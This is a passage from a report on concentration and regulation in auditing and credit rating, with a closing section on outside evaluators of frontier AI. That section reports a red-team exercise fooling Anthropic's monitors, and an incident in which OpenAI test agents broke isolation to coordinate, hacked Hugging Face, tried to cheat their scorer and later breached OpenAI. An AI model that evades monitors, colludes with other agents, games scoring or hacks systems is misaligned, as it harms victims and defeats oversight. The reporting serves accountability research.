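| S&P, 2022 (sales influence on a rating) | $20m | 0.7% of its ratings business's |
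| Egan-Jones, 2022 (several offences) | $1.7m | 12%, based on its 2017 revenue |

S&P and Moody's could bear such penalties better than an audit firm could. Both belong to very profitable listed companies, which can retain earnings and borrow more easily than a partnership. Clients also had little reason to leave. Because the cases were civil, no conviction threatened the agencies' registrations, and many investors' guidelines still called for ratings from S&P and Moody's.

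A large rating agency can survive a penalty many times greater than the SEC normally imposes, so fear of closing one can't explain why the SEC's own penalties are so much lower. The SEC's cases usually involved narrower offences, and the SEC cannot punish an agency simply for bad forecasts.

The settlements were still a weak deterrent in some ways. They came eight to ten years after most of the ratings in question, when many of the people responsible had probably moved on. Neither settlement barred the agency from rating mortgage bonds, and shareholders bore the cost.

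Private lawsuits had also become a greater risk to the agencies before Dodd-Frank. Agencies had long argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected ratings as opinions. According to Morgan Lewis, a federal court in 2009 and a California court in 2010 rejected this defence for ratings given only to a limited group of investors. CalPERS, which brought the California case, eventually recovered $255 million from S&P and Moody's. Investors could therefore win large sums even though the SEC had left the new expert liability unused.

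### Recent penalties and the power to revoke

The SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* lists 26 orders in enforcement cases against rating agencies up to January 2026, excluding those that named only individuals. Nine are against the big three (five against S&P, three against Moody's and one against Fitch). This count is poor evidence for or against leniency. Nine is a small number given that the three issue most ratings, but it averages three per agency, slightly more than the average for the smaller agencies, and some cases produced more than one order.

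Moody's paid $16.25 million in 2018 over weak internal controls and inconsistent use of rating symbols. In September 2024 the SEC fined six agencies a total of about $49 million for failing to keep employees' work-related messages. S&P and Moody's paid $20 million each, Fitch paid $8 million, and three smaller agencies paid the rest. The SEC's list includes no later enforcement case.

Two cases from 2022 can be compared more closely because both involved a rule that keeps sales staff and sales pressure out of rating decisions. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes how Egan-Jones broke it in July 2019. A client threatened to leave unless it received an overdue rating by 5:00 p.m. that day. Sean Egan, the firm's founder and head of ratings, promised to deliver it. A senior analyst on the rating committee would not vote because she lacked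 essential information. At 5:17 Egan took over as chair and another analyst replaced her, and four minutes later they approved a rating of BBB+. The client complained that this was too low but sent no supporting evidence, and a third committee that included Egan raised it to A-.

Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty and about $147,000 in repaid gains and interest. Egan paid $300,000 and had to stop taking part in ratings. S&P paid $20 million in November 2022 because commercial staff had pressured analysts over the rating of a mortgage bond.

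According to the order, one client supplied 13.9% of Egan-Jones's revenue in 2017, and the firm calculated that the part above the legal limit of 10% was $538,000. That implies total revenue of roughly $13.8 million, so the penalty was about 12% of the firm's 2017 revenue. The share of its 2022 revenue was probably lower because the firm had grown, but Egan-Jones still seems to have paid far more than S&P relative to its size. A heavier penalty was reasonable because Egan-Jones had also broken the 10% limit, rated four securities without properly disclosing that it lacked the registration for them, and violated its 2013 settlement. It is less clear that the penalty should have been more than ten times as heavy.

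European fines have been smaller still. The European Securities and Markets Authority fined Fitch €5.1 million in 2019 and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021 for failures to manage conflicts of interest involving their shareholders, and S&P €1.1 million in 2023 for releasing ratings too early. EU law sets a range of fines for each type of breach, so these low figures are weak evidence of what the regulator feared. The authority can withdraw an agency's registration, but has not done so to any of the big three.

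The SEC can suspend or revoke a rating agency's registration too, completely or for one class of securities. *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC* reports that no agency had lost any part of its NRSRO status before 2013. None of the big three has lost a registration as a punishment. Revoking one would be less drastic than revoking an audit firm's, because the agency could still publish ratings and many bonds would have a rating from another NRSRO. But many investors' guidelines and some remaining rules require NRSRO ratings, and S&P alone accounts for about half of those outstanding. Investors might have to sell bonds or rewrite their guidelines because of an offence the borrowers had no part in.

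### Taking ratings out of the rules

Dodd-Frank also tried to make investors and regulators rely less on ratings. Losing an agency would then do less harm, so the SEC could punish the large ones more freely, even without a new competitor.

The act required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to measure credit risk. The SEC took more than a decade to do this. It removed ratings from its net capital rule for securities dealers in 2013 and from its rule on what money market funds may hold in 2015, and made its last such change in 2023. Federal bank regulators also replaced ratings in their capital rules. However, the requirement did not apply to state insurance regulators, who still use ratings to set how much capital insurers must hold. Their national association accepts ratings from Egan-Jones, which probably explains some of the demand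 for the firm's private credit work. Banks in the EU also still use ratings to calculate their capital requirements.

Manns concluded in 2013, before the SEC had changed several of its main rules, that the removals had done little to reduce the agencies' influence. Ten years later, the big three still had about 94% of outstanding NRSRO ratings. Ratings were also popular before the government required them, so some demand would probably survive repeal.

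Ratings also have no obvious substitute. The closest is probably the price of a credit default swap, a contract in which one party pays a regular premium and the other compensates it if a borrower defaults. A rising premium suggests that traders think default is more likely. The premium responds faster than a rating, but Manns points out that speculators can distort it and that markets often overreact and then reverse. A rule that forced a bank to sell bonds whenever premiums jumped could make a panic worse. Swaps also don't exist for many smaller borrowers.

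Demand also persists because a rating is more useful when everybody uses the same scale. *A Financial Crisis Is a Terrible Thing to Waste* (Wrobel, 2013), an undergraduate thesis, describes this as a network effect. Investors can easily compare two bonds that both have S&P ratings, so they prefer S&P, and borrowers pay for the ratings that investors prefer. Changing a capital rule does not weaken this preference. Weakening it would probably take a widely trusted alternative, or a large group of investors rewriting their guidelines together.

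Manns also warned that if no rule required an NRSRO's rating, a large agency could give up its registration and escape the SEC's oversight, because agencies accept that oversight to get NRSRO status. A regulator may therefore lose some of its power over firms by making them less necessary, though none of the big three has given up its registration.

### Whether tougher liability improved ratings

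The SEC's letters suspended only one part of Dodd-Frank's liability reforms. Another part made it easier to sue an agency for fraud. According to Manns, investors previously had to allege facts strongly suggesting that the agency had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement. The act let them instead allege that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. Manns expected few additional lawsuits, because outsiders rarely learn how an agency investigated and an agency can protect itself by keeping thorough records. The act also gave the SEC more power to inspect and punish agencies.

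Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested the effect of these changes in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015). They compared corporate bond ratings by S&P, Moody's and Fitch before and after the act became law in July 2010. Their data ran from 2006 to 2012, and they controlled for the companies' finances and the state of the economy. If the act had made the agencies more careful, their ratings should have predicted defaults better and their downgrades should have given investors more information.

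They found no such improvement. Agencies gave lower ratings to comparable companies and issued more false warnings, meaning ratings below investment grade for bonds that did not default within a year. Share and bond prices also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The effects grew stronger as the act became more certain to pass.

The likely reason is that investors who lose money on a highly rated bond may sue the agency, while a company that pays too much interest because of a harsh rating rarely can. An agency can therefore protect itself by giving lower ratings, without doing any more analysis. The effect was strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share and where, according to the researchers, S&P and Moody's had more reputation to protect.

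The measure of false warnings counts every bond that is rated below investment grade and does not default within a year, even though such a rating never meant that default was likely that soon. If agencies rate 1,000 bonds below investment grade and 40 default within the year, the other 960 count as false warnings. If agencies then downgrade 100 more bonds to that level and none defaults, the total rises to 1,060. The increase shows that agencies have become stricter, but some of those bonds may have been riskier than their old ratings implied, so the weaker price reactions are better evidence that rating quality fell.

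The study also has no comparison group that was not subject to the act, and the years before the act included the worst financial crisis in decades. The researchers tried to rule out the business cycle as an explanation, but agencies embarrassed by their mortgage ratings might have become stricter without a new law. Wrobel's thesis examined the start of formal SEC regulation in 2007 and likewise found no effect on accuracy or stability, though the crisis makes that period even harder to interpret.

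The study also did not test the expert liability that the agencies refused in 2010. It covered corporate bonds, whereas the Ford Credit letters concerned asset-backed securities, whose ratings had been the least accurate in the crisis. Expert liability might have made agencies check the underlying loans more thoroughly, or it might only have led to lower ratings and higher fees. Nobody knows which, because the SEC suspended the requirement on the day the repeal took effect.

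## How stricter rules and the number of firms affect each other

More than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing US listed companies after Congress tightened regulation in 2002, but hardly any of them could have replaced one of the Big Four. Stricter rules therefore seem to have done little to make the largest firms harder to punish. Attempts to bring in new competitors have not made the largest firms much easier to punish, because the newcomers have mostly won smaller clients. More competition might make audits and ratings less reliable if firms compete by being lenient to the clients who pay them.

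### Why strictness can undermine itself

When a regulator closes a firm, concentration rises at once. If the firm is large, most of its clients go to the other large firms, as Andersen's and ChuoAoyama's did. Rules on registration, inspection and record-keeping raise concentration more slowly, by adding costs that are no lower for small firms. Suppose a new rule costs every audit firm $200,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 million from listed companies, but 0.01% for a firm that earns $2 billion. The small firm may decide that its listed clients are no longer worth keeping.

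Strict rules can also reduce a company's choice of auditors without driving any firm out of the market. Bans on auditing a company and consulting for it at the same time protect well against bias, but they are also the main reason a large bank might find only one eligible auditor.

The earlier deterrence model gives a rough test of whether strictness is worth the loss of competitors. More inspection raises p, the chance of catching a firm that skimps, while having fewer competitors raises D, the harm that another firm's exit would do. With the figures used there, a firm takes care as long as D is no more than p × £5 billion. If inspectors double the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.2, the limit on D rises from £500 million to £1 billion, so the harm from an exit would have to double before the extra inspections did more damage than good. Losing firms that could never have audited a multinational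 would raise that harm by much less.

### Which small auditors left

In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox studied auditors with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients and found that those that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) were worse than those that stayed. The firms that left had more often avoided the accounting profession's own peer reviews or failed to comply with PCAOB rules, and reviewers and inspectors had criticised them more severely. Their former clients were also more likely to receive a "going concern" opinion, which warns that a company may not survive the coming year, from the next auditor. DeFond and Lennox took this as a sign of better audits.

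Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, looked at the clients' accounts instead and did not find that the leavers were worse than the small firms that replaced them. They compared how often clients had to restate their accounts and the size of clients' unusual accruals, the parts of reported profit not yet received in cash that managers can most easily manipulate.

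Both results could be right. A firm that dislikes paperwork will tend to skip peer reviews and be the first to leave when regulation gets heavier, even if its audits are sound. A new auditor might issue more warnings because it does not know the client well. On the other hand, accruals and restatements are crude measures, especially for very small companies. Regulation probably pushed out some bad auditors, but it is much less clear that the good ones stayed.

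Inspections may not have been the main reason firms gave up clients. GAO asked 82 firms why they had resigned as auditor of a public company. About 15% said the cost and effort of PCAOB inspections had been of great or very great importance, and 60% said they had been of little or none. The survey may not have reached firms that had left the market altogether, and those firms might have answered differently.

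The number of audit firms registered with the PCAOB has fallen sharply since 2010, but this is a poor guide to the supply of auditors. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets*, by Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues, attributes an earlier surge in registrations largely to a 2009 requirement that auditors of securities brokers register. Most of the firms that later deregistered had done little auditing of public companies. Accounting Today's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026) reports that 1,444 firms were registered at the end of 2025, down 6% in a year, and that 863 of them did no work that required registration. Among firms that withdrew, 58% gave the lack of such work as their reason and only 7% cited increased regulation.

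Allison Henry of the Pennsylvania Institute of Certified Public Accountants is more pessimistic. In her Bloomberg Law opinion piece, *US Audit Board Proposal Would Preserve Quality and Ease Burdens* (2026), she argues that many firms have found listed clients not worth the cost, and that inactive registered firms are useful because they could enter or re-enter the market. Some could probably audit small listed companies, but a firm that has not audited any listed company for years will not be much help if KPMG closes.

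### The cost of growing

Costs that rise as a firm grows matter more for the too-few-to-fail argument, because they fall on the firms that might eventually challenge the Big Four. US law requires the PCAOB to inspect a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. A firm that grows from 95 such clients to 105 can therefore expect about three times as many inspections.

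*The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (2016) found that small and midsize firms did better audits, but also charged more for them, when the PCAOB inspected them every year. The higher fees reduce a growing firm's price advantage just as it starts to compete for larger clients.

The PCAOB has recently tried to lighten the burden. Its new quality control standard, QC 1000, originally required every registered firm to design a system of quality controls, even firms that had no relevant audits and planned none. The board dropped this requirement after smaller firms objected (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). It adopted this and other changes in September 2026, partly to reduce compliance costs (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved them on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026,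 *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The change seems sensible, since quality controls don't protect investors if a firm has no audits to apply them to, but it will mostly keep inactive firms on the register.

New auditors kept entering the market under the stricter regime. Kitto, Lamoreaux and Williams, in *The Quality of Audit Firms Entering the Public Company Audit Market*, counted 388 firms between 2004 and 2017 that had never audited a public company. These firms put less effort into their audits than comparison firms, and had more misstatements, inspection failings and disciplinary orders. They charged lower fees, and their clients were more likely to dismiss them later. They also accounted for more than 15% of the PCAOB's inspections of firms on the three-year cycle.

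An earlier version of the same work, *Do Entry Barriers to the Public Company Audit Market Deter Low Quality Audit Firms?*, raised the possibility that high barriers keep weak firms out. The later results make this plausible. BF Borgers shows how much harm a cheap auditor can do. Easier entry at the bottom of the market also would not help a regulator that wanted to suspend a Big Four firm.

### Opening the register of rating agencies

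The 2006 law that created formal registration for rating agencies had a modest effect on their number. GAO found that it had risen from seven to ten by 2010. It was nine in the SEC staff's 2019 report (summarised in Maine, 2020, *SEC issues credit rating reports on NRSRO activities, examination results*) and ten again at the end of 2024. The big three's share of outstanding ratings fell by less than five percentage points between 2007 and 2023. GAO thought in 2010 that the new agencies needed more time, and that the financial crisis had come at a bad moment for them because it shrank the market for bonds backed by loans. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation more than a decade later.

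Easier registration also made it harder to keep unsuitable agencies out. The SEC had 90 days to decide on an application and no express power to examine the applicant first. Its staff sometimes recommended approval despite unresolved concerns, and by July 2010 the SEC had accepted ten of eleven applicants. Egan-Jones made its false statements about its experience in an application from this period.

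Market shares differ greatly between types of bond. In *Finishing What Congress Started*, Richard Sibthorpe, an executive at the rival agency Morningstar DBRS, examines 5,588 investment-grade US corporate bonds outstanding at the end of 2024, excluding those of banks and utilities. S&P had rated 94.3% of them and Moody's 98.6%. New agencies have done much better with bonds backed by pools of loans. Each pool is a separate deal, so the issuer can easily choose a different agency next time, but if a company drops S&P, its existing investors may no longer be able to buy its bonds.

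Sibthorpe, who has an obvious interest in the matter, gives some striking examples. When the Federal Reserve began lending to companies during the pandemic, it at first accepted only the big three's ratings. Even CalPERS, which sued S&P and Moody's over faulty ratings, still accepts only the big three in several of its investment programmes. A new registration does little for a small agency if even an investor that has sued the large ones will not use its ratings.

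Sibthorpe also asks whether compliance costs protect the large agencies. Complying with the SEC's main record-keeping rule takes 11 rating agencies a total of about 3,883 hours a year, according to PRIA's *SEC Wants More Paperwork From Credit Raters* (2026). That is an average of 353 hours each, or about nine weeks' work for one employee. This is a bigger burden, relative to its size, for an agency with 20 analysts than for S&P, but it is very unlikely to be the reason the smaller agency stays small.

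Rules that require separate people for separate jobs are probably a heavier burden for small agencies. In 2019 Egan-Jones broke the rule that keeps sales out of rating decisions, which is much easier for S&P to follow because it has a whole sales department. The rule is still a good one, and a small agency that cannot keep selling and rating apart should not be exempt merely because the market needs more agencies.

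### Compulsory changes of auditor in Europe

Francis, Michas and Seavey (2013) recount in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* that in September 2011 the European Commission planned to require joint audits, in which two firms audit the same company and at least one comes from outside the Big Four. The Commission's formal proposal two months later was much milder. Its main measures were a change of auditor every six years and a ban on selling other services to audit clients.

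The law the EU finally passed in 2014 was milder still. It lets a company keep its auditor for ten years. National governments can extend this to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender, or 24 if it has joint auditors. The UK required a tender every ten years and a change of auditor after 20, and kept these rules when it left the EU.

Rotation gives challengers more chances to bid. If every FTSE 350 company changed auditor every 20 years, about 17 would switch in an average year. But more chances to bid do not help a firm that nobody considers suitable, and smaller firms gained nothing from the FTSE 350's changes of auditor in 2024.

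A compulsory change also takes away the company's current auditor, which is usually the one it prefers. This is why Gerakos and Syverson estimated a high cost for rotation. But rotation may indirectly benefit regulators, because companies that know they must change auditor have to keep at least one other firm free of conflicts, which would also help them if their auditor closed suddenly.

### The UK's abandoned reforms

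The collapse of Carillion led to a much more ambitious plan in the UK. Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform* describes four major reviews in 2018 and 2019. The first, by John Kingman, concluded that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) was not fit for purpose. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviewed the audit market, made two main proposals in April 2019.

The first was compulsory joint audits for most FTSE 350 companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. Both firms would sign the opinion and be liable for it. The smaller firm would get to know a large client, and could keep the audit going if a regulator suspended the other firm. When ChuoAoyama was suspended in 2006, its few clients that already had a second auditor could rely on that firm to continue. But joint audits have higher fees, and each auditor may assume the other has checked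 something. In 2021 ministers suggested a cheaper version, in which the smaller firm would audit some of a group's subsidiaries and the larger firm would remain responsible for the whole audit. The smaller firm would learn less about the client under this arrangement.

The CMA's other main proposal was for each Big Four firm to run its audit and consulting businesses separately, with different managers and accounts. The FRC got the firms to agree without a new law and gave them until June 2024 to finish. Separation may make auditors less anxious to please companies that buy consulting. But both businesses still belong to the same firm, so a consulting contract still disqualifies that firm from auditing the client. Only a full break-up would give companies more auditors to choose from. EY planned one for its global network but gave up in April 2023.

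In January 2026 the government dropped the bill it had promised for the reforms that needed legislation. According to AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform*, the bill would have replaced the FRC with a stronger regulator and extended the strictest audit rules to large private companies, but contained only a fraction of what the reviews had proposed. The minister, Blair McDougall, justified the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee, saying that some of the reforms would raise costs for business, that audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion, and that Parliament had little time (McDougall, 2026). He still intended to give the FRC a proper legal basis at some point.

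The accountants' professional body was disappointed but agreed that audit quality and the firms' resilience had greatly improved (ICAEW, 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the minister's justifications "specious" and warned that the FRC's progress could slip as political attention moved elsewhere. McDougall's second reason is a fair point about quality, but none of the three reasons concerns what the FRC would do if it needed to close one of the Big Four. That problem is about as serious as it was in 2018.

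### Mergers and private-equity money

Smaller firms can also try to catch up by merging. A merger of two firms raises the concentration index by twice the product of their shares, so if each has 2% of the market, the index rises by only 8 points. The merger may still help competition if the combined firm can take on clients that neither could have served alone.

Kitto, in *The Effects of Non-Big 4 Mergers on Audit Efficiency*, found some evidence of this. Companies that switched to a merged firm were larger and more complex than those that had switched to the firms that formed it. When mergers increased in a local market, the Big Four's profits there fell, but only on smaller clients. Mergers between firms in the same market also reduced the hours an audit took without reducing its quality.

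*The audit quality effects of small audit firm mergers* reached a less favourable conclusion about very small firms that merged between 2004 and 2016. After the mergers, PCAOB inspectors found more problems in the firms' work, and the firms' fees fell. The study treats lower fees as a sign of lower quality, but they could equally reflect the efficiency that Kitto found. The inspection results are stronger evidence of lower quality.

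Private-equity funds now finance such growth. Since 2021 they have bought into several mid-sized US firms, including EisnerAmper, Baker Tilly and Grant Thornton. State rules generally require accountants to control an audit firm, so the funds buy the tax and consulting business and leave the audits to a separate firm owned by the partners. Baker Tilly merged with Moss Adams, another large firm, in 2025. According to Ideagen, it has since entered the top ten auditors by number of SEC-registered clients.

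This money could help with a barrier described earlier, the difficulty of raising capital. For this reason, Oxera recommended in 2007 that EU countries let outsiders invest in audit firms. But the funds usually want to sell within a few years, which is little time to build a global network, and consulting may offer them a quicker return than auditing. An auditor must also be independent of its investor's other companies, so each deal leaves the firm with fewer potential clients. Neither mergers nor outside money has yet made any of the Big Four easy to replace.

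### Competing to please the client

Even if regulators could add more firms, the extra competition might lower standards. The risk is greatest for ratings, because a borrower can ask several agencies for preliminary ratings and publish only the ones it likes, a practice economists call ratings shopping.

It can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose that each agency has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a mediocre bond a top rating, and that their mistakes are independent. If the borrower can consult n agencies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

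| Agencies consulted | Chance of at least one top rating |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds the possibility that agencies knowingly inflate ratings. In its model, an agency is paid only if the borrower publishes its rating. Some investors take ratings at face value, and an agency caught inflating a rating loses future business. It will inflate if the fee is worth more than the business it expects to lose. Because the borrower can shop around for a better rating, two agencies may serve investors less well than one. Inflation is also more likely in a boom, when many investors are trusting and few bonds default.

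*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tests the effect of competition using Fitch's growth from the mid-1990s, which was faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, the ratings S&P and Moody's gave there became higher, less closely related to bond yields, and worse at predicting defaults.

Fitch did not choose its industries at random, which may explain these results. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, argued that unobserved differences between industries explained both Fitch's share and the higher ratings, and found no link between the two after accounting for those differences. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones began to cover it, at a time when investors rather than borrowers paid Egan-Jones. The effect of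 a new agency may therefore depend on who pays it. Borrowers can shop for a higher rating among the agencies they pay, whereas an agency paid by investors can expose poor ratings by the others.

Shopping for a favorable opinion is harder in auditing than in credit rating. A company normally has one auditor at a time, and a US listed company must announce when it changes auditor and report any disagreement with the old one. But managers can still hint to their auditor that they might switch to another firm.

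### Concentration and the quality of audits

Francis and colleagues compared the accounts of the Big Four's clients in 42 countries between 1999 and 2007. They treated small accruals, a readiness to report losses and prompt recognition of losses as signs of good audits. On all three measures, audits were better where the Big Four had a larger share of clients. Unusual accruals were smaller in a country and industry with a high share (the 90th percentile) than in one with a low share (the 10th), by about 7% of the average size of accruals.

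Quality was lower, however, where one or two of the Big Four were much larger than the others. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of inequality in their shares increased unusual accruals by about 4% of the average. The smallest of the four did no better or worse work than the largest.

The first finding does not mean that a dominant Big Four improves audits, because smaller firms' clients also tended to have better accounts in the same places. Francis and colleagues suggest that some countries have a stronger demand for good accounts. One explanation they offer for the second finding is that the smaller members of the Big Four may lack the staff to bid for a dominant firm's largest clients, and licensing rules limit how quickly they can bring in people from abroad. The same lack of staff would stop them from taking over those clients if a regulator closed the dominant firm. Both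 effects are small, and the database's information on auditors was unreliable after 2004, although the results were similar without the later years.

Research within the United States is just as mixed. Francis and colleagues cite one study of US cities in which the Big Four let clients manipulate earnings more where they were more dominant, and another in which accruals were smaller in more concentrated cities, which suggests less manipulation. Ciconte and Kitto (2025), in *Profit Persistence in the U.S. Audit Market*, found that Big Four audits with persistently high profits, which suggest weak competition, took fewer hours and were of higher quality, but they were cautious about cause and effect. Nam Ho concluded in a doctoral dissertation (2019) that quality is highest with a moderate amount of competition, because a monopolist has little reason to make an effort and very intense competition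 pushes auditors towards selling other services.

*The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* points out that market shares may also be a poor measure of competition, since a firm with a large share will still behave well if it fears new rivals. On balance, this research gives little reason to expect that a fifth or sixth large audit firm would improve the average audit. Another large firm might still be worth having, because regulators could then punish the others with less risk.

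### Paying for spare capacity

A rival firm can be useful to a client that wants a more lenient opinion, and to a regulator that needs somewhere to send a closed firm's clients. Some of the measures above help one of them much more than the other:

| Measure | Easier for clients to find a lenient firm? | Easier to replace a large firm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier registration for small auditors | Yes, for small companies | No |
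| More rating agencies that borrowers pay | Yes | Somewhat, for bonds backed by loans |
| More rating agencies that investors pay | No | Somewhat, if investors' guidelines accept them |
| Compulsory rotation | Probably not much | Slightly |
| Mergers of mid-sized audit firms | Probably not | Perhaps in the long run |
| Joint audits with a smaller firm | No, since both firms must sign | Yes |

Spare capacity is expensive because a firm has to train and pay auditors who have no work until another firm closes. No single company has much reason to pay for this, since the benefit would go to the clients of whichever firm closed. Joint audits partly solve the problem by giving the smaller firm paid work on the same accounts every year. The CMA would have exempted the largest and most complex companies at first, because smaller firms were not ready to audit them. Those companies would also have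 the most trouble finding a new auditor, so a regulator could not have relied on joint audits to close a Big Four firm safely until the exemption ended.

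## Who evaluates advanced AI systems, and under what rules

Fewer than a dozen organisations outside the leading AI developers seem able to examine those developers' models in depth, and only with the developers' permission. The developers decide how much evaluators see and can usually remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the other state laws passed by October 2026 let developers choose whether to be audited.

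### The few organisations with inside access

Anyone can test a released chatbot by asking it questions. An evaluator checking whether a developer would notice a model misbehaving inside the company needs unreleased models, training records and time with the staff who built the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI auditing" to mean checks that draw on such non-public information, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models. It found that most outside assessments still relied on public information.

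Many companies sell AI assurance in a broader sense. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for its clients. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Such work can help a client decide whether to use a product, but it rarely involves a leading developer's unreleased models.

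The organisations below do this deeper work or have announced plans to. There may be a few others, because evaluators do not always publicise their contracts.

| Evaluator | Speciality | Inside access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Whether developers could lose control of AI agents | Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Models that covertly work against their developers | Six staff at OpenAI for four months |
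| Transluce | Deception, manipulation and other model behaviour | Six weeks at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Training runs at OpenAI |
| Redwood Research | Risks from misbehaving AI agents | One researcher on an investigation at OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing | By agreement with developers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government testing and standards | By agreement with developers |
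| Accenture | A new general evaluation practice | Partnership with Anthropic |

METR is a nonprofit with 25 technical staff. Its listed donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies let it use their models for free. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an entry in a charity database, puts METR's 2025 budget at about $8.2 million.

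METR's work at Anthropic shows the value of inside access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside the company and played the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught them almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, as they can cover a model's written reasoning. The exercise took three weeks, METR reported, and nobody could have done it with the public version of a model.

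Ten government institutes have taken part in joint tests of AI models, but fewer could evaluate a leading model alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

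Accenture, a consulting company, is the most prominent commercial entrant. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic partnered with Accenture in the autumn of 2026 to create a full evaluation practice. The paper appears to count this as a case of a developer commissioning and paying its own evaluator. Accenture can probably hire much faster than a nonprofit can, but it will have to find qualified evaluators, and the paper says that the pool of them is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

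### Who grants access, who pays and who publishes

Developers usually give evaluators access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues say this lets a developer influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Kalkar and colleagues add that some developers have withheld details of their models or demanded results very quickly.

Evaluators that refuse payment may still depend on a developer for computing power. Adan and colleagues distinguish between a grant, which an evaluator controls for as long as it lasts, and credits, which the developer can withdraw. Testing a company's unreleased model also requires that company's permission, however well funded the evaluator is.

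Some secrecy is reasonable because a careless report could reveal trade secrets or help hackers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer, but outsiders may not know an evaluation is under way.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The best current practice reaches only the first, at which the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out any serious deception by the developer, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. So even an honest and competent evaluator could miss something a developer chose to hide.

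### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

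Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They agreed the following terms with OpenAI:

- They would answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July.
- They would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.
- They would take no payment, but OpenAI would supply free credits for its models.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

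The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They read or analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI seems to have been generous within the agreed scope. The published report states that, apart from the gaps it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. OpenAI did limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest.

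The scope was a bigger limitation because it left out the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI, such as whether its safeguards were adequate. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI itself examined the failure of its safeguards. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings. The METR team did not see this report before publication. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long, compared with 91 for the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

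The investigators used about $400,000 of credits in six days, equal to roughly 5% of METR's budget for all of 2025. They needed that many because many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, and only AI agents could get through them in time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberate lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limits tenfold and switch off a filter that interfered with work on hacking.

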